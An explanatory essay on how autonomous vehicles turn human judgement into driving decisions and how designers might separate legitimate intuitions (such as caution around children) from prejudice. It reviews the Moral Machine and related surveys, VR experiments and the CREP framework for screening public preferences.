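# Separating legitimate human intuitions from harmful bias in autonomous driving decisions

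## How a self-driving car comes to decide about people

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades these cars by level, and this section covers Levels 4 and 5, at which the car does all the driving without a person standing by to take over. Robotaxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. How such a car behaves around people depends on the engineers who built its software and the data they gave it.

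Engineers rely on human judgement to decide how a self-driving car should respond to people. Some survey the public, some write rules, and many train models on recordings of people driving. The judgement they gather contains both good sense and prejudice, with no labels to tell them apart.

When an adult and a child of about six are waiting at a kerb, a human driver who notices them will probably slow down, feeling that it would be wrong to pass a small child at full speed. That feeling is a moral intuition, a judgement about what is right that comes without conscious reasoning. The same driver might slow down slightly less if the pair were Black or shabbily dressed. That would be harmful bias, which means treating people differently without a defensible reason.

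The scene contains several sorts of information. Personal features include the child's age, the adult's sex, their skin colour, any disability and their social status. Structural features describe the situation: two people are at risk, they are standing on the kerb, and the car would have to swerve to give them more room. Survival-relevant facts change how likely someone is to be hit, hurt or killed. For example, a six-year-old may dart into the road, and a parked van can hide someone that short. Much of the difficulty arises because these categories overlap. Age is a personal feature that is also decent evidence of a survival-relevant fact, whereas skin colour has no bearing on whether a pedestrian is about to step out.

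### Detection, prediction, planning

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, Lim and Taeihagh (2019) divide the driving software into perception, decision-making and control. The decision-making software chooses the route first, then the manoeuvre (such as changing lanes or overtaking), then the exact path. The control software turns that path into a steering angle and a speed. After the car acts, it senses the result and repeats the process.

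A self-driving car must first detect what is around it. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, combines lidar, cameras and radar with a detailed stored map. Lidar measures three-dimensional shape with lasers, cameras can read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and copes with rain and fog. In the kerb scene, this stage must at least produce two objects labelled as pedestrians, each with a position, a size and a speed near zero.

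Software can discriminate only on features that leave some trace in its inputs, so it matters how much a car can know about the people around it. Holstein and Dodig-Crnkovic (2018), in *Avoiding the Intrinsic Unfairness of the Trolley Problem*, thought it could know very little. They wrote that sensors of that time might distinguish two groups of people by the volume of space they filled, but could not count the people in them or the passengers in another car. They also wrote that no car would know in advance whether a given person would die. That last point still holds, but the claim that the car knows little about individuals is out of date. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component, trained using Google's general-purpose model Gemini, that interprets camera images and can recognise, for instance, that a vehicle ahead is on fire. Waymo also uses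 such models to interpret a police officer's hand signals. Images good enough for these tasks are probably good enough to estimate a pedestrian's age or sex, whether or not any engineer asked for the estimate.

The software then estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds, assigning a probability to each possibility. The child will most likely stay put, but there is a small chance that the child steps out and a smaller chance that the adult does. Facts relevant to survival enter the calculation at this stage.

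The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, then compares candidate paths. In the classic design it scores each one with a formula, the cost function, and the lowest score wins. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives what he calls a primitive form of such a formula:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is a candidate path and x is a possible outcome. P(x | X) is the probability of x if the car takes path X, and s(x) is the severity of x. The planner multiplies probability by severity for each outcome and adds up the results. Goodall regards the probabilities as the hardest part technically and the severities as the hardest part morally, since someone has to put death, injury and damaged property on one scale.

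An example at the kerb, with invented numbers, illustrates this. Suppose hitting someone at full speed counts as 1,000 points of severity, hitting someone at a reduced speed counts as 300, and the planner adds 0.2 points for the delay of slowing down. With the child there, holding speed carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision and scores 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Slowing cuts the chance to 1 in 5,000 and scores 300 × 0.0002 + 0.2 = 0.26, so the car slows. If a second adult is there instead of the child and both chances are ten times smaller, holding speed scores 0.1 and slowing scores 0.206, so the car holds its speed.

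The car behaves differently around children because they are more likely to run into the road, not because the formula ranks a child's life above an adult's. Whether a designer may also assign a higher severity to a child's injury is a separate dispute about what age may be used for. If the delay penalty rises from 0.2 to 1, slowing for the child scores 1.06, so the car no longer slows, even though no number relating to children has changed.

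### Rules, scores and learned driving

A cost function is one of three ways to get human judgement into the software, and most real systems mix them.

The simplest method is a hand-written rule, such as "if a pedestrian stands within a metre of the carriageway, do not exceed 20 miles per hour". An engineer chose both limits, and anyone can read them and object. But computers apply rules literally. Goodall points out that a rule against ever harming a human would forbid sudden braking, even to avoid a collision, because it might give the passengers whiplash. The rule might also keep the car in the driveway, since entering traffic carries some risk of injuring someone. Engineers can add exceptions, but new situations keep arising, and someone has to decide what is right in each of them.

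When a car uses a cost function instead of rules, the judgement is encoded in the weights. The function can score any path, so it handles situations that nobody foresaw, but it is harder to inspect. Unlike a rule about children, a delay penalty that is too high can harm people without containing any reference to them. Some researchers have therefore proposed cost functions with explicitly ethical terms.

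Models trained on human driving learn their judgement from examples. In the simplest version, engineers record people driving and train a neural network to reproduce the path the human took in each scene. Waymo's research model EMMA, for example, maps camera video and routing text directly to the points that the car should drive through next, as Hwang explains in *Waymo's EMMA* (2025). If the recorded drivers slowed down near children, such a model can learn to do the same without any code about children. If those drivers left less room for some pedestrians than for others, it can learn that too, without any engineer having written or approved the behaviour. Lim and Taeihagh warn that correlations in the data could lead a car to allocate more risk to people of a certain gender, age or state of health. Theirs is a literature review, so it shows how bias could enter but not how often it does.

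Besides imitation, Waymo uses reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises its driving model for what it does in simulation. The reward still depends on human judgement, as a cost function does, because someone has to decide how many points the model loses for braking hard or passing too close. Waymo adds that it once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers and that its driverless mileage now far exceeds them. That should dilute the habits learned from those drivers. Whether it removes them depends on whether the automated critic that grades the driving was built to detect them, and the faults Waymo lists for it concern safety, traffic law, smoothness and comfort.

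The industry has been moving from hand-written towards learned systems. Early systems used a separate module for each job, such as finding pedestrians or reading traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains the switch to fewer and larger models partly as a way to learn what is relevant from data "rather than brittle human priors". This is a fair engineering argument, and many hand-written assumptions are brittle. But data that record human behaviour also contain human priors, which are unlabelled. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going even further towards learned systems.

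Waymo has kept one written safeguard, a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. The company argues that this check is needed because it is hard to understand how a purely learned system reaches its decisions. The layer protects against collisions but would do little about prejudice, because a car could pass one pedestrian at a metre and a half and another at a metre and a quarter and satisfy both physical limits and traffic law each time.

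### Three kinds of decision

The decisions that come out of all this differ a great deal in how often they arise.

A self-driving car's everyday decisions about people are whether to yield, how fast to drive and how much room to leave. For example, it has to decide whether to stop for two people at the kerb, and how close to pass if they wave it on. Usually nobody is in danger, but these decisions affect how courteously people are treated, how long they wait and whether they feel safe crossing the street.

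A self-driving car distributes small risks among road users as it manoeuvres. If it moves half a metre away from the kerb, a child standing there is a little safer and a motorcyclist in the next lane is a little less safe. Neither is likely to be hurt on any one occasion, but if cars consistently favour one group over millions of such manoeuvres, the other bears more of the danger on the road.

In rare crashes, someone will be hit whatever the car does. Roboticists call the position just before such a crash an inevitable collision state, and Goodall argues that even a car with perfect software will sometimes be in one. For example, a car boxed in by traffic at a red light cannot escape a distracted lorry driver coming up behind. In a harder example, a bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can go off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving it alone. It can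 hit the bus head-on, with moderate harm to both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course but causes the worst collision with the bus if, as is likely, it does not. Public debate has focused on cases like this, especially through the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about whom a car should spare.

The first two kinds are far more common, and Waymo's own figures give some idea of how much more. By September 2026, Waymo was carrying public riders without a driver in 14 cities. In March 2026 it reported 500,000 paid rides a week, up from 50,000 in May 2024, as Oh notes in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Its cars had driven just over 220 million miles without a driver by the end of that month, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June, according to its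 safety page. Over those 271.3 million miles, according to the same page, there were 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, and 0.01 with a serious injury or a death. Seven of the crashes injured a pedestrian, while Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same miles.

Seven injuries in 271.3 million miles is about one per 39 million miles. If a car met only one pedestrian per mile, which is surely too low for central San Francisco, it would make about 39 million decisions about how to treat a pedestrian for each one that ended in an injury. Even an injury doesn't imply a true dilemma, which requires a hazard that appears too late for braking, at least two paths still open, a victim on each, and software that recognises all of this in time.

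Good everyday driving also makes dilemmas rarer, because a car that has already slowed for a child seldom has to choose between hitting the child and hitting someone else. Holstein and Dodig-Crnkovic describe how a car can work out the free space around it and keep to a speed at which it could stop within that space.

The rarity of serious crashes doesn't mean designers can ignore them. Goodall argues that a human driver decides how to crash on the spot, while the car follows logic that someone coded months or years earlier. Every vehicle running the same software would make the same choice, so that choice is effectively a policy. But because crashes are rare, harmful bias is likely to have most of its effect in everyday encounters, where it is also easier to detect. Seven crashes are too few to show whether a fleet treats one group of pedestrians worse than another, but everyday encounters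 are numerous enough. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), Hubbard cites state data showing that Waymo gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in September in California alone. At that volume, even a small difference in how readily the cars yield to different groups would show up quickly if someone recorded it.

### The designer's problem

Suppose an engineer has thousands of recordings of drivers approaching kerbs like the one above. The drivers slow down more when a child is present and less when the adult is Black. For a model trained to match the recordings, these are the same type of pattern, a link between how people look and how fast the car goes, and the model will match human driving best if it learns both. More recordings of the same drivers would only reinforce both patterns.

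A designer should keep some human reactions to the pair at the kerb and discard others, but the car cannot distinguish between them until somebody gives it a criterion.

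## Collecting people's judgements about who should be spared

Public opinion is one possible criterion for separating legitimate intuitions from bias. If nearly everyone would save a child before an adult, and hardly anyone would save an executive before a homeless person, a designer might keep the first preference and drop the second. Researchers have asked millions of people about such choices, and the answers depend a good deal on how they ask.

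### The Moral Machine experiment

The largest collection of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and two pictures of what it could do next (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018, *The Moral Machine experiment*). In one example, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Every dilemma was a forced choice, meaning that visitors had to pick one victim or group of victims and had no option to treat them equally. About 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these decisions, in ten languages.

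The dilemmas varied nine attributes. Four were personal features: age, sex, physical fitness and social status. Three were structural features: how many would die, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. The other two were species (people or pets) and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve comprised two each on age, sex, fitness, status, species and number. In each of those twelve, the site also randomized who would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians had the right to cross.

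A single answer to such a dilemma is hard to interpret. Someone who saves two girls on a crossing and lets an old man in the car die may care about age, sex, number or the fact that the girls were on foot. Awad and colleagues separated these motives with conjoint analysis, a statistical method that averages over many answers. For age, the calculation is

effect of age = P(spared | young) − P(spared | elderly)

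where each probability is an average over all the combinations of the other attributes. Because the site set those attributes at random, young characters sat in the car or crossed illegally about as often as elderly ones did. Over millions of dilemmas these differences cancel out, leaving the effect of age. An effect of 0 would mean that age made no difference, and an effect of 1 would mean that people always spared the young.

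The effect of age was 0.49, which means that when a young group faced an elderly one, respondents saved the young about 74.5% of the time and the elderly about 25.5%. Only the preferences for people over pets and for more lives over fewer were similarly strong. The next strongest preferences were for sparing people who cross legally, then people of higher status. The preferences for fit characters and for women were weaker but still clear, and those for sparing pedestrians and keeping the car on course were the weakest.

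These numbers measure how often an attribute tipped the decision, not whether people think it should count. A visitor who considers sex irrelevant still has to choose, and if they usually save the woman, their choices look the same as those of someone who believes women's lives matter more.

Respondents' own characteristics made little difference to whom they spared. Among the 492,921 who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, age, education, sex, income, politics and religion each shifted the effects by less than 0.1, and none reversed a preference. Both men and women tended to spare women, though the tendency was weaker among men.

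Countries differed more, and Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by how similar their nine effects were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French ties. The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, which also showed unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people.

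Some of this variation seems to reflect people's surroundings. In countries with greater economic inequality, respondents distinguished more sharply between high-status and low-status characters. Awad and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Daily contact with inequality may influence moral preferences, or egalitarian norms may influence both the economy and people's answers. Either way, the correlation is a reason not to treat the status preference as a considered view about whose life is worth more.

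The sample is also unrepresentative because visitors chose to take part. Awad and colleagues describe them as probably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who take an interest in driverless cars, and warn policymakers not to treat the data as definitive. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. The huge total sample makes the estimates very precise (the standard error for age is 0.0008), but it doesn't correct for self-selection. In the dilemmas, visitors also knew for certain who each character was and who would die, which no real car can know.

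### Adding the option of equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that forcing people to choose had produced much of their apparent preference for unequal treatment. They asked roughly representative samples of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons eight plain questions, one for each attribute except species. A random half had to choose, for instance, between a car that kills men to save women and one that kills women to save men. The other half could also choose a car that treats the lives of men and women equally.

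The half who had to choose whom to save gave much the same answers as visitors to the Moral Machine, so the new sample and simpler questions can't explain the other half's answers. In the forced-choice half, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% of those who could choose to treat men and women equally did so. About 80% chose equality between children and elderly people. The number of lives was the only attribute on which equality was not the most popular answer.

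The two figures for sex can both be true of the same people. Because Bigman and Gray split their sample at random, the two halves probably held much the same views. If 87.7% of people would save the woman when forced and 97.9% would choose equality when free, at least 85.6% would do both. So the typical respondent would rather the car ignored sex but would save the woman if forced to choose, and it would be a mistake to read that tie-breaker as a policy.

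The Moral Machine never asked visitors to choose between Black and white victims. Bigman and Gray argue that if it had, the answers might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would have concluded that the public wants self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

The second study addressed the worry that people liked the equal option because it didn't mention killing. This time, 843 Americans could choose a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most still chose it when the people differed in sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) or status (84.7%). But when they differed in lawfulness, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. This is perhaps unsurprising, since crossing against a signal is an action rather than a personal trait.

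In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on structural features, such as the number of lives. The second car's decisions also depended on personal features such as age, sex and status, and 89.9% of participants rejected it. This result does not show which personal features people objected to, because they had to accept or reject them all together. Someone who wanted cars to favour children but was appalled by favouring the rich could not say so.

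In their 2020 reply, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the first study, in which two of the three answers described killing somebody and the third referred only to treating lives equally. They pointed out that the policy of equal treatment could also be described as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also noted that with the more neutral wording of the second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. This is a fair criticism of the 97.9% figure, but not of the majorities for equality on sex, fitness and status, which remained with the new wording.

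Awad and colleagues added that visitors to the Moral Machine could have ignored age by deciding on other grounds every time. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. That is correct, but visitors would have needed the discipline to do this without any suggestion from the site, and Awad and colleagues concede that visitors could not directly express a preference for equality.

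Their best evidence came from previously unpublished data. After a session, visitors could open a page with one slider for each attribute. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and leaving it in the middle meant valuing both equally. In all, 585,531 people moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the page. They still strongly favoured saving people over pets, more lives, the young and those crossing legally. For sex and fitness, the most common position was equality. The sliders clearly contradicted the dilemmas only on status, where people who had favoured high-status characters in their choices now said that status shouldn't matter.

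Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on their earlier choices. People tend to give answers close to a starting point like that, so some of the agreement between the sliders and the dilemmas may come from where the sliders started. This makes the result for status more convincing, because people had to move the slider away from the estimate to reach the middle.

| Attribute | Moral Machine dilemmas | Bigman and Gray, equality allowed | Moral Machine sliders |
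|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Save more | Save more | Save more |
| Age | Save the young | Equality | Save the young |
| Sex | Save women, weakly | Equality | Equality |
| Fitness | Save the fit, weakly | Equality | Equality |
| Status | Save higher status | Equality | Equality |

When people can choose equality, the two research groups disagree on only one personal feature in the table, age. The difference may come from the sample, the anchored sliders, the wording or the answer format. A slider lets someone favour children a little, while Bigman and Gray's question offered only equality or a rule that always sacrifices one side.

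### Behind a virtual wheel

Clicking on a cartoon is very different from driving, so Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues at Osnabrück University in Germany put 105 participants in virtual-reality headsets for *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017). Participants drove down a suburban street until two obstacles appeared out of the fog, one in each lane. The obstacles included objects, animals and people, and participants had either one or four seconds to choose a lane.

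The researchers then tested whether a single number for each obstacle, a "value of life", could predict the choices. Leaving aside a small reluctance to change lanes, their model is

P(a spared rather than b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_a − v_b))

where v_a and v_b are the values of the two obstacles. The fitted value was 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man. The difference of 0.64 gives a 65.5% chance of saving the boy. With four seconds to decide, the model predicted 91.6% of choices correctly.

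An engineer could put a formula like that directly into a cost function, but a cruder model that gave all single humans the same value did practically as well, at 91.2%. Most trials set unlike things against each other, such as a person and an object, so the experiment provides little evidence of how drivers rank people. It contained only five slow trials of a man against a woman (the woman survived four) and seven fast ones (the man survived four). Sütfeld and colleagues suggested basing a car's decisions on human choices made in the same context. Keeling (2017) objected to this proposal in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, a commentary on their paper.

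The experiment did show that drivers made more mistakes when they had less time. In some trials one lane was empty, so hitting the obstacle was almost certainly a mistake. Drivers made that mistake 2.8% of the time with four seconds to decide and 12.0% with one second. Records of split-second swerves would therefore include errors as well as moral judgements.

A larger experiment from the same university appears in both *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) and *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018). Both papers report 216 recruits, with 189 included in the analysis, and they give the same numbers of men and women and the same average age of 24.32. The papers almost certainly describe the same people, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

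These drivers hit one person rather than two, four or six in 95.4% of trials. In about 90% of trials they saved a child rather than an adult or an elderly man, and in 72% they saved the adult rather than the elderly man. Most also mounted the pavement and killed one pedestrian there to save a group in the road, 85% to save two people and about 92% to save three or more. When they could save others only by driving into a chasm, 52% gave up their own virtual lives for two people and roughly 70% did so for five or more. However, the drivers risked only virtual death, and Bergmann and colleagues acknowledge that real survival instincts were missing.

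People might save children because children have more life ahead of them, or because they think a child is more likely to die when hit by a car. One condition, which added a kneeling man about as tall as the child, helps separate these reasons. Faulhaber and colleagues used him to check whether drivers were just sparing the smaller figure, while Bergmann and colleagues reasoned that his head was lower, which made him more vulnerable to injury. Drivers saved him over a standing man in 62% of trials, so height or vulnerability seems to matter. But 79% still saved the child over the kneeling man, so that probably explains only part of the preference for children. The test is imperfect because the researchers didn't ask drivers how badly they expected each figure to be hurt, and some drivers said afterwards that a car going 36 km/h was too slow to kill anyone.

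*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people's choices depend on the headset, the realism of the scene and the time they have to respond. In the first study, 85 people made choices both in a realistic scene and in a version that replaced the scene with text, some wearing a headset and some at an ordinary screen. In the second, 93 people wore headsets and had either about four seconds or between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds to respond. Across all conditions, people saved women in about 60% of cases, children in about 90% and the elderly in about 10%. The differences between conditions were small by comparison, with two exceptions. In the second study, participants valued elderly people more in the realistic scene than in the text, and extreme time pressure weakened the effect of age.

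This limits the claim that the method changes the answer. Moving from text to virtual reality made little difference, whereas adding one more answer option to a questionnaire overturned the result for sex. But every condition at Osnabrück was a forced choice, so the agreement between text and virtual reality shows that both measure the same tie-breaking preferences, but not that drivers would want a car to act on them.

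### Whose seat, and how much time

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) redrew the Moral Machine's pictures for seven studies in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*. They varied where respondents imagined themselves and how long they had to think. In the first study, the car had to kill either one pedestrian or one passenger. Each respondent imagined being the pedestrian, the passenger or an onlooker. Half had five seconds to answer and half had 30.

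Respondents sacrificed the pedestrian in 21.5% of quick answers and 36.5% of slow ones. Those who imagined being the passenger did so in 32.4% of cases, compared with 22.8% for those who imagined being the pedestrian. The rate for onlookers was 30.7%, close to that for passengers. Frank and colleagues suspect that this is because most of their sample often travelled by car. If so, a survey that asks people to judge "neutrally" may unintentionally collect judgements made from a passenger's perspective.

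The online evidence for an effect of time needs some caution. The survey software did not enforce the time limits, so the researchers dropped anyone who took more than seven seconds in the quick condition or less than seven in the slow one, about a quarter of the sample. The slow group therefore contained only people who chose to deliberate, and they may have differed from the rest to begin with. The seventh study avoided this problem by enforcing the limits in a laboratory in Denmark, where 128 people made 84 decisions each and nobody was excluded. Onlookers sacrificed pedestrians in 38.8% of quick decisions and 49.6% of slow ones, so the effect persisted but was smaller than the online studies had suggested.

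Two of the studies show how a detail in a drawing can change people's moral judgements. In the fifth, Frank and colleagues moved the passenger from the front seat to the back, and the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian more than doubled, even though the car drove itself either way and the picture showed no steering wheel. Respondents apparently held a passenger in the "driver's" seat partly responsible. In the sixth, respondents were less willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed at a red light than one who crossed properly, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers realised that the light in the picture could also have applied to the car. When they redrew the scene for the seventh study with separate lights for the car and the pedestrian, the effect reversed, and the odds of sacrificing someone who crossed on red were 3.63 times those for someone who obeyed the signal.

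Even the preference for children varied between studies. In the fourth study, replacing one of two adult passengers with a child made no detectable difference. In the laboratory, a child among the passengers raised the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by half. That effect was modest compared with the result at Osnabrück, where nine in ten people saved the child, but age was often the only difference between the two figures there.

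### Ordinary traffic

Everything so far concerns crashes in which somebody must be hit. Much less research deals with everyday driving. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) showed people minor traffic incidents and asked them to rate how acceptable the driver's conduct was from 1 to 10, rather than choose between victims.

In one scene, a parent is rushing a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The researchers varied whether the parent was caring or abusive, whether they stopped or sped up to beat the red light, and whether the child arrived on time or missed school after a minor collision. The first study analysed answers from 457 professional ethicists. About half read the scenes, and the rest watched them as computer-generated videos.

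| Average rating out of 10 | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Driver kept the traffic rule | 3.79 | 4.94 |
| Driver broke the traffic rule | 5.17 | 3.28 |
| No collision | 5.47 | 4.18 |
| Collision | 3.50 | 4.05 |
| Driver of good character | 5.01 | 5.97 |
| Driver of bad character | 3.95 | 2.25 |

Ethicists who read the scenes rated breaking the rule as more acceptable than keeping it, while those who watched them on video rated it as less acceptable. The outcome strongly affected ratings in text but barely affected them on video. The medium therefore changed the answer here, unlike in the Osnabrück dilemmas. One possible reason is that the stakes are spelled out in a dilemma, while people have to decide for themselves what is worth noticing in an everyday scene. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have treated the violation as minor or imagined circumstances that excused it,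 but their design can't confirm this. Respondents' preferred moral theory made no measurable difference, so the reversal is unlikely to reflect a philosophical split.

Although people were asked to rate what the driver did, the driver's character affected their ratings in both formats and was the strongest influence in the video format. An abusive parent who stops at a yellow light is driving just as well as a caring parent who does the same. If raters grade recorded driving for a carmaker, their opinion of the driver could affect the grades in the same way.

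The second study tested 146 students in a room with a 360-degree screen, and character again had a strong and consistent effect. Both studies looked at human drivers, and neither varied the pedestrian's age, sex or skin colour. A designer can learn something from them about how people judge routine driving, but not whether people think a car should slow down more for one person than for another.

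### Choosing a method and reading a gap

A forced choice is useful when the car can't avoid choosing and the designer needs to know which of two considerations people put first, for example whether saving one more life justifies a swerve. It is a poor way to find out whether a feature should count at all. Finding that out requires a question that includes the option to treat both sides equally, asked in at least two wordings, one of which states that people will die. Virtual driving shows what people do in a few seconds, including their mistakes. For routine driving, it is sensible to show the same scene in text and on video and to distrust any result that appears in only one.

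Some designers will look for prejudice by comparing the choices people make in forced dilemmas with the principles they state. In the Moral Machine, visitors favoured high-status characters but said, when asked directly, that status shouldn't count. Awad and colleagues read this as a possible implicit bias, one that the same people would be unhappy to see a car act on. Designers shouldn't build a preference into a car when the people who supplied it reject it.

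But a gap like this can have innocent causes. Respondents who were forced to choose may only have been breaking a tie, as most of those who saved the woman probably were. Flattering wording may have influenced the principle they stated. They may also have been considering something that affects survival but that the researcher never mentioned, such as how badly a child or a kneeling man would be hurt. Or the picture may have misled them, as the traffic light did.

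These explanations make different predictions, so a designer can test them. Asking the same people both questions shows whether individuals contradict themselves. Stating each person's chance of survival means respondents don't have to guess about injury. Adding a second homeless person to a choice between one executive and one homeless person helps to identify whether status is a tie-breaker. Someone who saves the executive over one homeless person, but not over two, is giving status less weight than a life. Even that weaker preference may be a prejudice. The lack of a gap doesn't prove that a preference is sound either, since people can hold a prejudice openly and state it as a principle.

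## Screening those judgements for prejudice and error

If most people in a country openly wanted cars to spare their own ethnic group first, comparing their choices with their stated principles would not expose the prejudice, because the two would match. To reject that preference, a designer needs a standard from outside the survey.

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) set out the fullest published procedure for applying such a standard. They designed CREP for new technologies in general and tried it out on the Moral Machine's results.

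"The Moral Machine experiment" offered its three strongest preferences, for people over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old, as building blocks for machine ethics. Savulescu and colleagues object that a preference's strength is a poor test of whether it should be used. The ranking changes by region. In the Eastern cluster, the preference for people who cross legally was stronger than the preference for the young, and in the Southern cluster, the preference for people of high status was nearly as strong as the preference for the young. More importantly, a strong preference can still be a prejudice. Not long ago, nearly everyone in some societies believed that women should be subordinate to men.

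### From survey answers to a policy

CREP adapts reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls outlined in 1951. Someone using it compares their judgements about particular cases with their general principles, and revises one or the other until they fit. For example, a person who believes that all lives count equally, but feels that a car should save the executive rather than the homeless person, has to revise either the principle or the judgement. Rawls wanted the starting judgements to come from people who are impartial, know the facts and try to overcome their own prejudices.

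CREP starts from the public's judgements instead of one careful thinker's. It also has the more modest goal of finding a policy that several moral theories can support, without settling which theory is true.

The first step is to discard bad data. Savulescu and colleagues want respondents who understand the questions, have time to think, and give the same answers when the questions are reordered or reworded. The sample should also represent the whole population. This step should catch errors like the misleading traffic light in Frank and colleagues' drawing.

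Framing effects can be identified as errors without taking a moral position, because they are inconsistencies in which people give different answers to what is really the same question. Where screening does need a moral claim, it should use only claims that nobody seriously contests. For instance, a designer can dismiss an intuition driven by skin colour alone without consulting any moral theory. This is reasonable, but it works only because people now agree about skin colour, and a society that didn't agree would let the prejudice through at this stage.

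Better questions also have limits. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), an article on computational ways of finding common ground, emphasises that the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences, and that surveys seldom capture these objectively. If so, a designer can check whether an answer is stable but may never find a wording that reveals what people "really" want.

The next check compares what people say with what they do. Savulescu and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive that diagnosis do so. The two figures come from different groups of women, which may explain part of the gap. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues found that answers can differ even within one survey in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for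 non-medical traits* (2026). Most people were more comfortable with testing embryos for a disease than for a trait like low IQ. But when they had to pick an embryo using test results, they avoided a higher chance of low IQ about as often as a higher chance of heart disease, according to the University of Oxford's summary.

Large surveys rarely come with data on how respondents behave, so Savulescu and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between what people say and what they do in a small study, perhaps in virtual reality, and using it to correct the large survey. This makes sense when people mispredict what they would do, but it is dangerous when their behaviour is prejudiced. If people say that every pedestrian deserves the same courtesy but yield less often to Black pedestrians, correcting the survey to match their driving would add that prejudice to the results.

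The designer then tests the remaining preferences against moral theories. The more theories support a preference, the stronger the case for letting it influence policy. If all or most reasonable theories reject it, the designer drops it, however popular it is. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a popular preference that some theories support and others reject.

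Finally, people deliberate, starting with citizens' juries where possible. The juries' conclusions pass to a smaller group that can include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and members of the groups most affected. That group's proposal then enters the ordinary democratic process. After the cars are on the road, someone should also collect and audit their decisions, because the software may not behave as its designers intended.

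### Four preferences and three theories

Savulescu and colleagues worked through four preferences as an illustration. Three came from the Moral Machine. The fourth, a preference for saving non-disabled people over disabled people, came from an earlier survey about intensive care.

They judged the Moral Machine's data to be robust. Respondents' backgrounds had little effect on the results, and people who read descriptions of the dilemmas answered like those who only saw pictures. However, this check did not test the answer options, and in Bigman and Gray's survey, offering equal treatment as an option had overturned the preferences on sex, fitness, status and age. Under CREP's rule about wording, those four preferences should have failed the first stage, or at least been surveyed again.

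The next step was to compare the preferences with three theories. Kantian ethics holds that every person has a dignity that forbids sacrificing their rights for other people's benefit. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Rawls's version of contractualism holds that the right rule is the one people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which of the people affected they would be.

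| Preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Against, on a strict reading | For | For | Keep |
| Women over men | Against | Against | Against | Reject, however popular |
| Young over old | Against | For | For, at least when the gap is large | Contested, perhaps only for large gaps |
| Non-disabled over disabled | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps for very severe disability only | Open until the facts are clearer |

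The strict Kantian reading on numbers comes from the philosopher John Taurek, who imagined a rescuer able to reach either one person or five. Tossing a coin gives all six the same 50% chance. But someone behind the veil of ignorance, equally likely to be any of the six, would have a 5/6 chance of surviving if the rescuer saves the larger group and only a 1/2 chance if the rescuer tosses a coin. In the intensive care survey, only two of 109 people chose the coin toss over saving five. Kantians needn't accept the coin toss either. The German ethics commission, which shares their objection to sorting people by personal features, stresses not sacrificing uninvolved people.

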